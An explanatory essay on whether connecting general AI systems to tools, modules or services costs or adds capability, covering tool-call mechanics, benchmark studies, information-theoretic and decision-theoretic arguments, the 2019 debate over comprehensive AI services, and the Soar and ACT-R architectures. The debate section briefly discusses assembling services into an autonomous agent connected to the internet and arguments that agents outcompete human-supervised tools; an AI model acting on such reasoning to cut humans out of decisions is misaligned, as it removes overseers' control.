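# Do interfaces between specialised tools and a general AI system reduce its overall capability?

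## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A general AI system handles many kinds of task. The usual example today is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, translate and write code. Engineers often connect such a system to tools, which are specialised programs outside it, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The interface is everything that passes between the system and the tool, together with the form it has to take.

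One view is that interfaces reduce capability because information and skill are lost at the boundary, so a single system that had learned the whole job would do better. The opposing view is that a well-designed interface adds capability, because the tool is good at tasks that the general system does badly or can't do. The two views clashed in a 2019 dispute over AI services and unified systems, but much of the question doesn't depend on language models.

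Five friends share a restaurant bill of 187.40, of which 45.00 was for wine, and one of them drank none. They ask a chatbot what each should pay. Giving the chatbot a calculator prevents errors in the division, but the calculator receives only the calculation that the chatbot writes for it. If the chatbot writes 187.40 ÷ 5, the calculator correctly returns 37.48, but that isn't what anyone owes. The friend who drank no wine owes 28.48, and the other four owe 39.73 each. The calculator can't catch the mistake because it received no information about the wine. Whether the calculator helps depends on whether errors are more common in the arithmetic or in setting up the calculation, and on whether having a calculator makes the chatbot worse at the setup.

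### One tool call, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can't look anything up or run programs. It can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the instructions, the question, the conversation so far and the model's own output. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, software executes it, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

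Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool. The software sends the model the user's question and a description of the tool, which consists of a name (get_weather), a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it needs, here a location. This description goes into the context window with everything else. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the quality of the description affects the tool's performance more than any other factor.

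The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model can answer directly or call the tool. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) explains that the model generates its output from the question and the tool descriptions together, and that the output may contain a call. No separate part of the model decides whether to make one. In this example, the output contains a call, which consists of the tool's name and one argument, "San Francisco, CA".

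The model stops there, and the harness takes over. The harness is the software around a model that shows it the task, runs its tool calls and manages its context. Here it reads the call, looks up the weather and adds the result, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", to the conversation. The model then generates again from the longer text, and this time it outputs an answer for the user. If it had output another call, the harness would have repeated these steps. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives the developer's description of the tool and the result of the call, but never the tool's code.

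The interface carries limited information, and it can fail in several places. The tool's description may be vague. The model may call a tool it doesn't need, or answer from memory when it should have called one. It may also supply the wrong arguments. Anthropic warns that a model asked only "What's the weather?" may fill in New York. Even a tool the model never calls takes up space, because tool definitions count against the context limit, as OpenAI's *Function calling* explains. A single tool takes up little. On Claude Opus 5.5, the standard text that enables tool use is 286 tokens, not counting tool descriptions, while context windows now often hold hundreds of thousands. Many tools together take up more, and OpenAI makes a soft suggestion to keep fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

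Early systems had a handful of tools. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Toolformer, one of the first language models trained to use tools, had a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translator and a calendar. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives developers a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data.

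Some specialised parts work without tool calls. A module is a specialised component of a larger system that communicates with the rest through a fixed channel. A pipeline is a chain of separately trained parts in which each passes its output to the next, as when a speech recogniser sends a transcript to a translation program. In end-to-end training, the alternative to a pipeline, engineers train all the parts together on the final result, so the system also learns what should pass between them.

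### Four meanings of "reduces capability"

"Interfaces reduce capability" can mean four different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Comparison | What it sets against what | With the restaurant bill |
|---|---|---|
| On-task effect | The same model with and without the tool, on tasks the tool is meant for | Does the chatbot split bills better with the calculator? |
| Off-task effect | The same model with and without the tool, on tasks that don't need it | Does the chatbot write a worse birthday poem with a calculator attached? |
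| Trained-in comparison | A system using a tool or module, and a system that has learned the same skill itself | Would a chatbot with thorough training in arithmetic beat the chatbot with the calculator? |
| Interface comparison | The same model on the same task, through two different interfaces | Does it matter whether the calculator accepts one sum at a time or a whole script? |

Success here means the share of tasks the system gets right, and each of the two effects is a change in that share. A person can consistently accept the claim in one sense and reject it in another. The view that a system trained as a whole would do better concerns the trained-in comparison. A calculator that raises a model's score by 20 points doesn't refute that view, because a model that had learned arithmetic properly might have gained 30. Poor performance through a clumsy interface doesn't confirm it either,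 because that interface alone may be the cause.

On-task effects are the easiest to measure, by running the model with and without tools and subtracting one score from the other. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) does this for a range of models and datasets in mathematics and factual knowledge, and finds gains for some combinations of model and dataset and losses for others. The largest average gain was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from more than one document, tool use added more text than on any other dataset but improved the answers only a little.

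A single on-task figure can combine separate gains and losses, though. *Are Tools All We Need* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school-level word problems, most of them padded with related but useless text, and compared plain step-by-step reasoning with an agent that had a calculator. All three models did worse with the calculator. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, fell from 85.4% to 52.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 90.7% to 76.6%. The study also tested two intermediate conditions. In one, the model had to write in the tool-calling format but had no tool. In the other, it went through the whole calling procedure with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful. For Qwen3-4B, the format lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the procedure lowered it by a further 54.2. Real calculator output then raised it by 21.4, leaving a net loss of 33.4. The paper calls the loss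 from the procedure the tool-use tax.

So the calculator did help, but the model still did worse overall. The rest of the diagnosis is less certain. A dummy calculator may mislead a model in ways that a working one wouldn't, so the dummy, rather than the procedure, probably accounts for some of the 54 points. The paper presents the result as one about distracting text, but the padding can't be the main cause, because the gap for Qwen3-4B was even wider on the clean problems (91.0% against 51.2%). The results fit a simpler explanation, which is that these models could already do the arithmetic, so the calculator had little to add, and they handled it badly. On HotpotQA, the same three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

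Comparisons between interfaces can give different results for different models. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help* (2026) tested the effect of removing all of a coding agent's tools except one that runs code. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, this cut costs by 19.9% for the Codex agent and raised them by 14.4% for the Claude agent, though the increase was not statistically significant. These figures measure costs rather than success rates, but they suggest that any judgement of an interface should specify the model.

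### The data-processing inequality

The most rigorous argument for the claim is a theorem from information theory. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If Z is computed only from Y, and Y only from X, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A transcript made from a recording of speech can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the recording does, and it usually contains less, because tone and hesitation are lost. A translation program that is given only the transcript can't recover them, however good it is. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which applies to every pipeline.

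The data-processing inequality doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that each step in the chain from X to Y to Z depends only on the step before it. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) proves that data-processing inequalities hold exactly when a system is "computationally isolated", meaning that it evolves without an external memory. A search engine is an external memory, and its result depends on millions of web pages as well as the query, so the chain doesn't describe it.

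A calculator has no such store of facts. The figures on the restaurant bill already fix the answer of 39.73, so by the standard measure a calculator adds no information, even though it's useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The standard measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text because the observer could work out the text from it. Xu and colleagues instead measure the information that a limited observer can use, given the kinds of prediction it can make. On their measure, decryption creates usable information, and the data-processing inequality fails. A tool likewise creates usable information for a model when it does a computation the model can't do reliably.

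It also matters whether an interface replaces a signal or adds to it. In the speech pipeline, the transcript replaces the recording. In a tool call, the result joins the original question in the model's context window. Since I(X; Y, Z) is never less than I(X; Y), the model loses no information. But a tool call does limit the information going the other way, because the tool receives only the arguments, which is how the wine was left out. The theorem is therefore a serious argument against pipelines but a much weaker one against tools. Even for pipelines, it gives only an upper bound, not an estimate. If the task is to transcribe a telephone number, losing the tone of voice does no harm.

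### Errors along a chain

A second argument for the claim is that every interface adds steps, such as writing the request and reading the reply, and each step can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a ten-step job succeeds with probability 0.95 to the power 10, or about 0.60. For a hundred-step job, the probability is about 0.006.

The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that nothing downstream repairs them. Both assumptions are often false. For example, an error message from a code interpreter gives the model a chance to try again. More importantly, a tool also replaces steps the model would otherwise do itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model on its own gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, so it completes the job 60% of the time. With a flawless calculator, it has to write each call correctly (98%) and read each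 result correctly (99%), which makes 97% per step and 74% for the job. If writing and reading are each two percentage points less accurate, at 96% and 97%, the figures fall to 93% per step and 49% for the job, which is worse than having no calculator.

Code execution can matter most in long chains of steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two sizes of the model Qwen3-Thinking on problems of increasing depth. The experimenters let the models execute code at depth 31, then switched execution off but kept the history. At depth 32, accuracy on the next step was between 0 and 0.4%, no better than guessing among 220 options, and further attempts didn't restore it. The larger model often used less text with the tool than without it, because running code replaced long written calculations.

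### The option to ignore a tool

The best argument on the other side comes from decision theory. In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

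One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can work only in fine weather. With invented numbers, the chance of fine weather is 40%, and the trip gains him 10 if it's fine and loses him 6 if it rains. Going is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 on average and staying at home is worth 0, so he goes. If he gets a perfect forecast for free, he travels only on fine Sundays and the average rises to 4. If the forecast is worthless, he ignores it and the average stays at 0.4. A forecast lets him choose a plan for each prediction instead of one plan for every Sunday, and he can still choose the same plan regardless. In Good's notation, the sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum.

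A tool that a system may ignore is an option of this kind. If the tool uses no time or other resources, an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with it than without it, though bad luck may make it do worse on a given occasion. Xu and colleagues include the same condition, which they call "optional ignorance", in their definition of usable information. The observer must be free to disregard what it receives, so what it receives never has negative value.

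Language models sometimes perform worse when given a tool. Good's theorem helps find the cause, because one of its conditions must have failed. The philosophical post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* challenges those conditions in general and rejects the theorem as usually stated. For language models, four conditions could have failed.

A general system may make poor decisions about when to use a tool. *Translate-R1* (2026) gave a model a translation tool and used rewards to train it to solve problems in 22 languages. Its results improved, but by the end it translated almost everything, including text in languages it already handled well. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it looks, because a correct answer earned the full reward with or without the tool, so the training did not discourage unnecessary translation.

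Good's proof requires that looking at the evidence leave the rest of the problem unchanged. This may not hold for a tool, because its description and results take up context, and the added text can change the model's other answers. Studies disagree about how much this harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could find everything they needed and even when the experimenters hid the extra text from them. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hiding text is itself disruptive. When Liu tested one small model on recalling a four-digit code, adding 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text barely reduced its accuracy. Hiding the same text reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points,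 and filling the space with statements that resembled the right one brought accuracy down to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more.

Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and from models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu acknowledges that longer inputs may still hurt reasoning. Neither paper tested tool descriptions. If Liu's result also holds for tool descriptions, adding one unrelated tool should do almost no harm, while having two similar search tools side by side should cause problems.

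Developers can force some models to call a tool, which removes the option to ignore it. According to Anthropic, a forced call also skips the model's "thinking", the reasoning it would otherwise write out first, and several of the company's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't allow forced calls. An experiment that forces every call doesn't measure the value of having a tool available.

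The last possible cause of reduced capability is training. In Good's argument, the agent is the same with or without the evidence. But training a model to use a tool changes the model, which may help or harm its other skills. Anthropic says its models call certain standard tools more reliably because they were trained on exactly those formats, but it gives no figures for this or for what that training might have displaced.

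### The break-even rule

A system in real use meets a mixture of tasks, so the on-task and off-task effects have to go into one sum. Suppose a share p of the tasks needs the tool. On those tasks the tool raises success by g percentage points, and on all the others it lowers success by l points. The net effect is

pg − (1 − p)l.

The tool pays when this is above zero, that is, when pg > (1 − p)l. Adding pl to both sides gives p(g + l) > l, and so

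p > l / (g + l).

With the invented values g = 40 and l = 5, the system breaks even when 5/45 of the tasks, about 11%, need the tool. It loses 2.75 points overall (2 gained, 4.75 lost) if 5% of the tasks need the tool, and gains 4 points if 20% do. A small loss on common tasks can therefore outweigh a large gain on rare ones, and researchers have measured off-task losses for even a single unneeded tool. If g is negative, as it was for the calculator in the word problems, and l isn't, the tool isn't worthwhile for any share of tasks.

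*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help* gives a simpler version, credited to Zhang and colleagues, in which a tool helps only when the gain on the task exceeds the loss from carrying its definition in the prompt. The share p matters because experiments tend to fix it without saying so. A benchmark built around a tool has p = 1 and measures the gain g, while a general examination that doesn't require the tool has p = 0 and measures the loss l. Two research groups can therefore correctly report opposite effects for the same tool.

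The values of g, l and p depend on how the tools are connected to the model. A harness that attaches the calculator only to requests containing numbers raises p for the calls where the calculator is present. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* describes a search function that lets a model find one tool among thousands without having all their descriptions in its context window. That should lower l, but the model must also decide whether to search for a tool whose description it hasn't yet seen.

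## The 2019 dispute over AI services and unified systems

In January 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler (2019) challenged the view that a system trained as a whole would do better, arguing that general capability would come from many bounded AI services working together. His main concern was safety. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI had typically imagined one powerful agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler thought developers could get the same abilities from services that people can test and monitor separately. But if a unified system did the work much better, developers would have a strong reason to build one, so much of the debate that followed was about whether boundaries between services reduce performance.

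### How the services model works

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a document is a service, even if it translates better than any human and knows a great deal of history and science. A service may be a tool that another system calls or a module inside a larger system.

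Some of the services develop new services. If nothing in the collection can do a task, a development service trains a new system for it or assembles one from existing parts. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, and treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He concludes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. But this settles only which tasks the services can do, and they could still do each one worse than a unified system.

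Something also has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests using vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network learns to use as descriptions, so that similar things get similar lists. Joint training would place tasks and services in the same space, and each task would go to a service close to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors t and s,

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

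which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a request to label the objects in a street photograph has the vector (0.96, 0.28), a scene-analysis service has (1, 0) and a translation service has (0, 1). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.28, so the request goes to scene analysis. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a slower service that develops a new one.

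This would help a system choose a service, but the service would still have only the information in the request, like the calculator given the restaurant bill.

### The case against a single system

Drexler thinks a unified system would only seem simpler than a set of services, though people often assume it would be both simpler and more fluid. An agent that could drive, translate and prove theorems would need something to do each job and something to coordinate them, so it would contain the equivalent of the services. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that integration takes no work, but it doesn't show that connections between services would work as well as connections inside a network, where parts can exchange thousands of numbers that training has shaped for the purpose.

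Drexler also doubts that end-to-end training could usefully produce a general system. Such training needs an input, an output and a measure of success, and general capability involves many combinations of the three. He asks what combination would efficiently train one system in conversation, driving and AI research, and notes that transferring skills was hard even between similar games. He was thinking mainly of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. But the variety of tasks alone doesn't support his conclusion, because developers could train one network on all of them, each with its own measure of success. He also has to assume that when a network learns very different tasks together, learning one helps little with the others or interferes with them.

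Separate parts have the practical advantage that many systems can use them. A car that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but this is common on playgrounds, so Drexler expects a model of human behaviour that draws on many settings to serve the car better. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might struggle to discover the mathematics it needs, and could get it from a system that specialises in mathematics. The playground example is an argument for broad training rather than for separate parts, because a single network that learned from roads and playgrounds would also have seen children chase balls. The mathematics example is a better argument for an interface, because the specialised system can do something that the physics system would find hard to learn.

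Drexler's most distinctive argument is that distant skills have few direct links. In emails to Shah, he listed organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics, image interpretation, algorithm design and traffic planning, and expected few direct links among the 21 pairs they form. If knowing Greek does nothing for traffic planning, even a very narrow interface between the two loses nothing of value. In the report, Drexler draws a similar argument from how companies divide labour. Chemists and financial managers can train in parallel because neither field depends much on the other, and coordinating them takes only a small part of what each knows.

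Shah suspected that the sparseness came from the limits of human minds, but said he didn't know how to argue for this further. One commenter on his summary, lemonhope, proposed an experiment that would connect the internal layers of two networks that do different tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, and measure how strong the connections become in training. A strong connection might still be useless, so the experiment should also compare the networks' scores with and without it.

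The argument also has a gap, because two skills with no direct link can rely on the same third ability. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, makes this point in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He observes that humans reuse most of the same cognitive faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, he thinks it would probably be more efficient to unify them. Drexler could answer that many services can call one shared service. The better arrangement would depend on how often they called it and how much information each call carried.

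### Shah's claim about particular tasks

Shah argues that for any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular collection of services. He expects modular systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them gradually. His claim is only about performance on the task, and he agrees with Drexler that a structured system will generalise better to conditions unlike those it was trained in.

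His main evidence is that performance in computer vision and language processing, and to some extent in robotics, rose sharply when researchers moved from modular systems to end-to-end training. He adds that some academics who work across fields make contributions that more experienced specialists couldn't, which suggests that ways of solving problems carry over from one field to another. He also points out that people's intuitive models of one another are far better than psychology's explicit theories, despite a huge amount of research. Humans do tackle large tasks in a structured way, but he attributes this to their limited brains and experience.

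The history is good evidence about single tasks. Even on those tasks, the older systems often had hand-designed parts, so some of the gain may have come from learning the parts rather than from removing the boundaries between them. The psychology example is ambiguous in the same way, since an intuitive model of other people could be a module. The example of the academics is more relevant to the sparse-links argument, but a few successes don't show how common useful links are.

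Even if Shah is right that end-to-end training works best for each task, a single system might not be best at all of them. Suppose, with invented scores, that modular services get 88 on translation and 91 on driving. A network trained end to end on translation gets 92, and another trained end to end on driving gets 95. But a single network trained on both tasks might get 90 on translation and 89 on driving, which beats the services at one and loses at the other. Drexler could accept Shah's point about individual tasks, because a collection of networks trained end to end is still a collection of services. Shah also expects a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone can build one, but the evidence from vision and language processing doesn't establish that.

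The condition "given enough computing power, data and model size" also makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a modular system does better, a defender can say that the integrated one wasn't large enough. A sufficiently large network could in principle contain a copy of every service and would then do at least as well as the collection, but developers would still have to produce that network with training they can afford. A model of any size also has to get new or private information from outside, so the claim can apply only to tasks that a system could do from its training and the input it is given.

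Shah's concession about unfamiliar conditions is also major, because systems in real use often encounter cases unlike their training data. A test drawn from the same source as that data would not reveal the weakness.

### Services that learn together

Shah published parts of the email exchange, with Drexler's permission. In it, Drexler replied that whatever mechanism integrates the parts of a unified agent should work equally well between services. Services can communicate in vectors that have no meaning to a human reader, and developers can jointly fine-tune services that often work together.

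A commenter called jvmncs described what this might look like. A language service turns a piece of text into a vector r, which goes to a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translation program. Each of these makes errors, which we can write as E₁, E₂ and E₃. Each program learns from its own errors, but it also sends a signal back to the language service showing how its error would change if r changed slightly. The language service adds the signals,

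∂E₁/∂r + ∂E₂/∂r + ∂E₃/∂r,

and adjusts itself to reduce the total error. The services keep their separate jobs, but they now learn much as the parts of an end-to-end system do. Developers could train some groups of services together in this way and leave others separate, so there is a spectrum between the two designs.

Adding the signals together could also cause trouble when the tasks are very different. If translation would benefit from raising one of the numbers in r and autocorrect from lowering it, their signals partly cancel, and each may do worse than it would with its own language service. The method is also limited in practice because an ordinary calculator sends back no such signal. jvmncs suggests a more general method for services that don't fit the scheme neatly, but with a calculator, only the system that calls it would learn anything.

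Shah broadly agreed with jvmncs and said he very rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. He worried that the shared vectors would become more specialised and harder for people to interpret. That would weaken Drexler's case for safety, which relies partly on people being able to see what passes between services. Drexler can answer the objection about performance, but only by giving up some of the transparency that made services attractive to him. If services exchange learned vectors and train together, Drexler and Shah have much less to disagree about regarding capability.

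### Human-specified and learned interfaces

Ngo objects to human-specified interfaces, in which people decide in advance what passes between the parts and what it means, as with a weather tool that takes the name of a place. In a learned interface, training determines this, and people may not be able to read the result. Ngo argues that a system whose interfaces must be human-specified, or even just comprehensible to humans, will be very uncompetitive with one that learns them freely, because people aren't smart enough to understand how the best representations work. He says this isn't an argument against modularity. A system could have many modules and learn both their roles and the connections between them, as some speech systems now do in part.

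One of Drexler's examples supports Ngo's distinction. In a 2017 translation system by Shazeer and colleagues, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts all had the same design, but during training they specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning. Drexler takes this as evidence that specialisation helps even with a task that looks indivisible. That seems right, but the system learned this division of labour without people assigning it, so the example is evidence for modules but not for interfaces that people specify.

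Ngo also argues that many complex tasks don't split easily into subtasks. His example is the essay he was writing, for which he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. But his impression came from conversations and reading, and he corrected his summary after Drexler commented on early drafts, so he had learned a complicated set of ideas fairly well through ordinary language. He also warns that he has probably still misrepresented Drexler in places, which is the kind of loss we would expect if his argument is right. Even a task that can't be split between services may benefit from one, as when an essayist who has to do all the thinking alone uses a search engine to check a quotation.

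Services also need something to combine them for new tasks, and Ngo thinks this "overseer" would need a broad understanding of the world. If so, the services would have a general system at their centre, which would conflict with Drexler's picture of bounded parts. This would not be an argument against interfaces, since a language model that calls tools is a general system of this kind.

Wei Dai, another commenter on Shah's summary, raised nearly the opposite problem. He asked why someone couldn't build an AGI by connecting a planning service to a service that carries out plans, and then to the internet. He was challenging Drexler's expectation that services would arrive well before dangerous agents, but his objection depends on interfaces causing little loss of capability. Drexler faces a problem either way, because developers have a reason to build unified systems if the loss is large, and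 can assemble the services into an agent if it is small.

### Autonomy and the analogy with firms

One commenter objected to Drexler by citing Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which uses "tool" in a different sense from this report. In the essay, a Tool AI, such as a map program that suggests routes, only provides information, and a human decides what to do with it. An Agent AI acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because humans slow the process down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. He also expects agents to be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and how much computation to spend.

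Gwern's essay is about autonomy more than interfaces. He counts the use of external software, databases and the internet among the things that make agents more intelligent, which supports the view that interfaces add capability. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should never be worse than a Tool AI, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a Tool AI can do. Like Good's argument about free evidence, this always favours the system with more options, so it can't be used to choose between a unified system and a set of services if each can do things the other can't.

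In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares the dispute to an old question about the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant companies, but Hanson notes that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge. A firm does better to make something itself when the work must be tightly coordinated with its core decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics put too little weight on such patterns, and he calls it a "vast exaggeration" to conclude from current machine learning that far more capable systems will have little internal structure.

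The analogy suggests a sensible rule of placing boundaries where it is easy to specify what one side needs from the other. This is easy for a calculation but not for an overall impression of someone's ideas. However, the analogy doesn't show how many tasks are of each kind, and the costs of running a large firm may have no counterpart in a large network. Ngo could also accept internal structure, since he objects only to requiring people to design or understand it.

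### What each side predicts

None of the participants used the four comparisons, but their arguments imply predictions for most of them.

| Comparison | Drexler | Shah | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-task effect | A gain where the tool has a competence the general system lacks | A gain at first, shrinking as models grow | A gain on tasks that separate cleanly, less on those that don't |
| Off-task effect | Little or none, because distant skills have few links | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
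| Trained-in comparison | Separate competencies win across a broad range of tasks | The integrated system wins at any particular task with enough resources, but generalises less well to unfamiliar conditions | A system free to learn its own structure wins, and it may contain modules |
| Interface comparison | Jointly trained services work better together | More integrated connections perform better but are harder to read | Learned interfaces beat human-specified ones |

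Drexler and Shah differ most clearly on the trained-in comparison, and a fair version of it would include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The off-task effect hardly came up. The participants were discussing services that had their own inputs, whereas a language model's tool descriptions share a context window with everything else it reads.

### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Later models could use a single network to converse, translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry or law. This is strong evidence against Drexler's doubt that a single system could usefully learn very different tasks. He had asked what input, output and objective such a system could have, and predicting the next token of text turned out to be a workable answer for a wide range of tasks. This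 success doesn't refute everything he wrote, because his explicit target was reinforcement learning across radically different tasks, including driving, and learning to predict text doesn't teach a model to drive.

The evidence on sparse links is less clear. One network can learn Greek and organic chemistry without either helping the other, and any benefit from learning them together may come from a general ability to read. To test the argument, researchers would have to remove one subject from the training data and see whether performance on the other fell.

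Drexler and Ngo also disagreed about how systems would take on new tasks. Drexler expected a development service to fill gaps by training or adapting a system, with some delay. Ngo thought a unified system that picked up new tasks as quickly as humans do would be more efficient, because it wouldn't need retraining. Language models that can follow a new instruction or copy a few examples in the context window are evidence for Ngo's view. But the same ability lets a model use an unfamiliar tool after reading its description, so human-specified interfaces hinder a system less than he expected. People fix the format of a tool call, while the model has learned from data how to fill it in. Participants in the 2019 debate treated human-readable interfaces as a handicap and didn't anticipate a general system whose best-trained skill would be using written language.

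Drexler did anticipate that neural networks would use conventional software, through interfaces that would at worst be like those people already use. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". His claim of a good fit is fair as a description of how companies now connect models to tools. It is less convincing about where capability comes from, because one general model now does many jobs that he expected separately developed services to do.

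Shah expected integrated systems to replace modular ones, which fits the way single models took over many separate language tasks. The growth from a handful of tools in Toolformer to thousands in later systems is weak evidence against his view. Developers should need fewer tools if larger models simply absorb their skills, but many of these tools provide fresh or private information that a model can't learn in advance. Calculators and code interpreters are a better test, because a model could in principle learn to do what they do.

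## The cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R

Drexler and Ngo disagreed about whether people should decide what passes between the parts of an AI system. Researchers on cognitive architectures had been making such decisions for decades. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies its memories, how it represents knowledge, how it chooses its next action and the channels between its modules. To make an agent for a particular task, such as flying a simulated aircraft, researchers add knowledge without changing the architecture. Two of the best-known examples are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's work on human memory.

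Newell gave the main argument for building such systems. In 1973 he complained that psychologists were playing "twenty questions with nature", dividing the mind into hundreds of separate phenomena and rarely putting them back together. A model of memory that assumes perfect attention and a model of attention that assumes perfect memory could each fit their own data and still be impossible to combine. In a unified theory, the same memories and timings have to explain every task, so a value researchers choose to fit one experiment limits how they can explain the next. A collection of small models also leaves open how the parts would communicate.

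Newell wanted a single theory, but one that still divided the mind into parts. Both architectures consist of modules for general functions such as perception, memory and movement, and learning can't change the connections between them. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that neither system has a separate module for planning or language. Those abilities have to come from many small steps in which the general modules work together.

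### ACT-R's buffers and rules

ACT-R's modules include vision, hand movement and declarative memory, which stores facts such as 2 + 3 = 5. Each module communicates through buffers. A buffer holds one chunk, which is a small set of labelled values, such as the two numbers and the sum in 2 + 3 = 5. Procedural memory contains rules of the form "if the buffers contain this, do that". These rules can read and change only the buffers, so they cannot use a module's result until it appears in a buffer.

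Suppose someone sees "2 + 3" on a screen and has to type the answer. The vision module fills its buffer with a chunk describing the two numbers. A rule matches that chunk and the current goal, and sends declarative memory a request for a fact about adding 2 and 3. Declarative memory finds the fact and replaces the request in the buffer with it. A second rule reads the 5 and sends the hand module a command to press the key. Only one rule fires at a time, and declarative memory handles only one request at a time. When several rules match, ACT-R tends to choose those that have led to reward in the past. Selecting and carrying out a rule takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour.

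The buffers leave out some useful information. Facts are retrieved from declarative memory partly by their activation, a number that rises when the system has used a fact recently or often. The rules don't have access to this number, so a fact selected by a narrow margin looks the same in the buffer as one selected by a wide margin. The rules can test whether a retrieval succeeded, and the time it took gives an agent some indirect evidence of the activation. Laird suggests that an architecture could show the activation in the buffer as a sign of confidence. This would be an easy improvement to the interface, though the agent would have to learn what the number meant.

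Small buffers also create extra work. If a task produces more intermediate results than the buffers can hold, ACT-R has to store some of them in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Because the standard buffers are too small for some tasks, people who build ACT-R agents for practical use often add task-specific ones, for example to hold partial results while the agent processes a sentence.

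### Soar's impasses and chunking

Soar has a similar set of modules, but its working memory is a network of linked facts with no size limit. Rules can read all of it, and many rules can fire at once. Some propose operators, which are possible next actions, and others compare the proposals. Soar then selects only one operator at a time, and further rules carry it out.

Sometimes the rules don't determine what to do. They may propose no operator, propose several with no reason to prefer one, or select one without specifying how to apply it. In Soar, this is an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes it as a branch in the control cycle, which otherwise goes straight from selecting an operator to applying it. Soar then creates a substate, a temporary workspace for finding the missing knowledge.

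Take a delivery robot that comes to a junction and has rules proposing both left and right, but none that compares them. In the substate, it imagines going left and finds from its map that the corridor is closed. It then imagines going right and reaches the office it wants. This gives it a reason to prefer right, so the impasse ends and Soar deletes the substate. A learning mechanism called chunking now traces which facts led to the result and makes a new rule from them, roughly "at this junction, if the left corridor is closed and the office is to the right, prefer right". The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. (A chunk in ACT-R is a bundle of values, but in Soar the word also means a rule learned in this way.)

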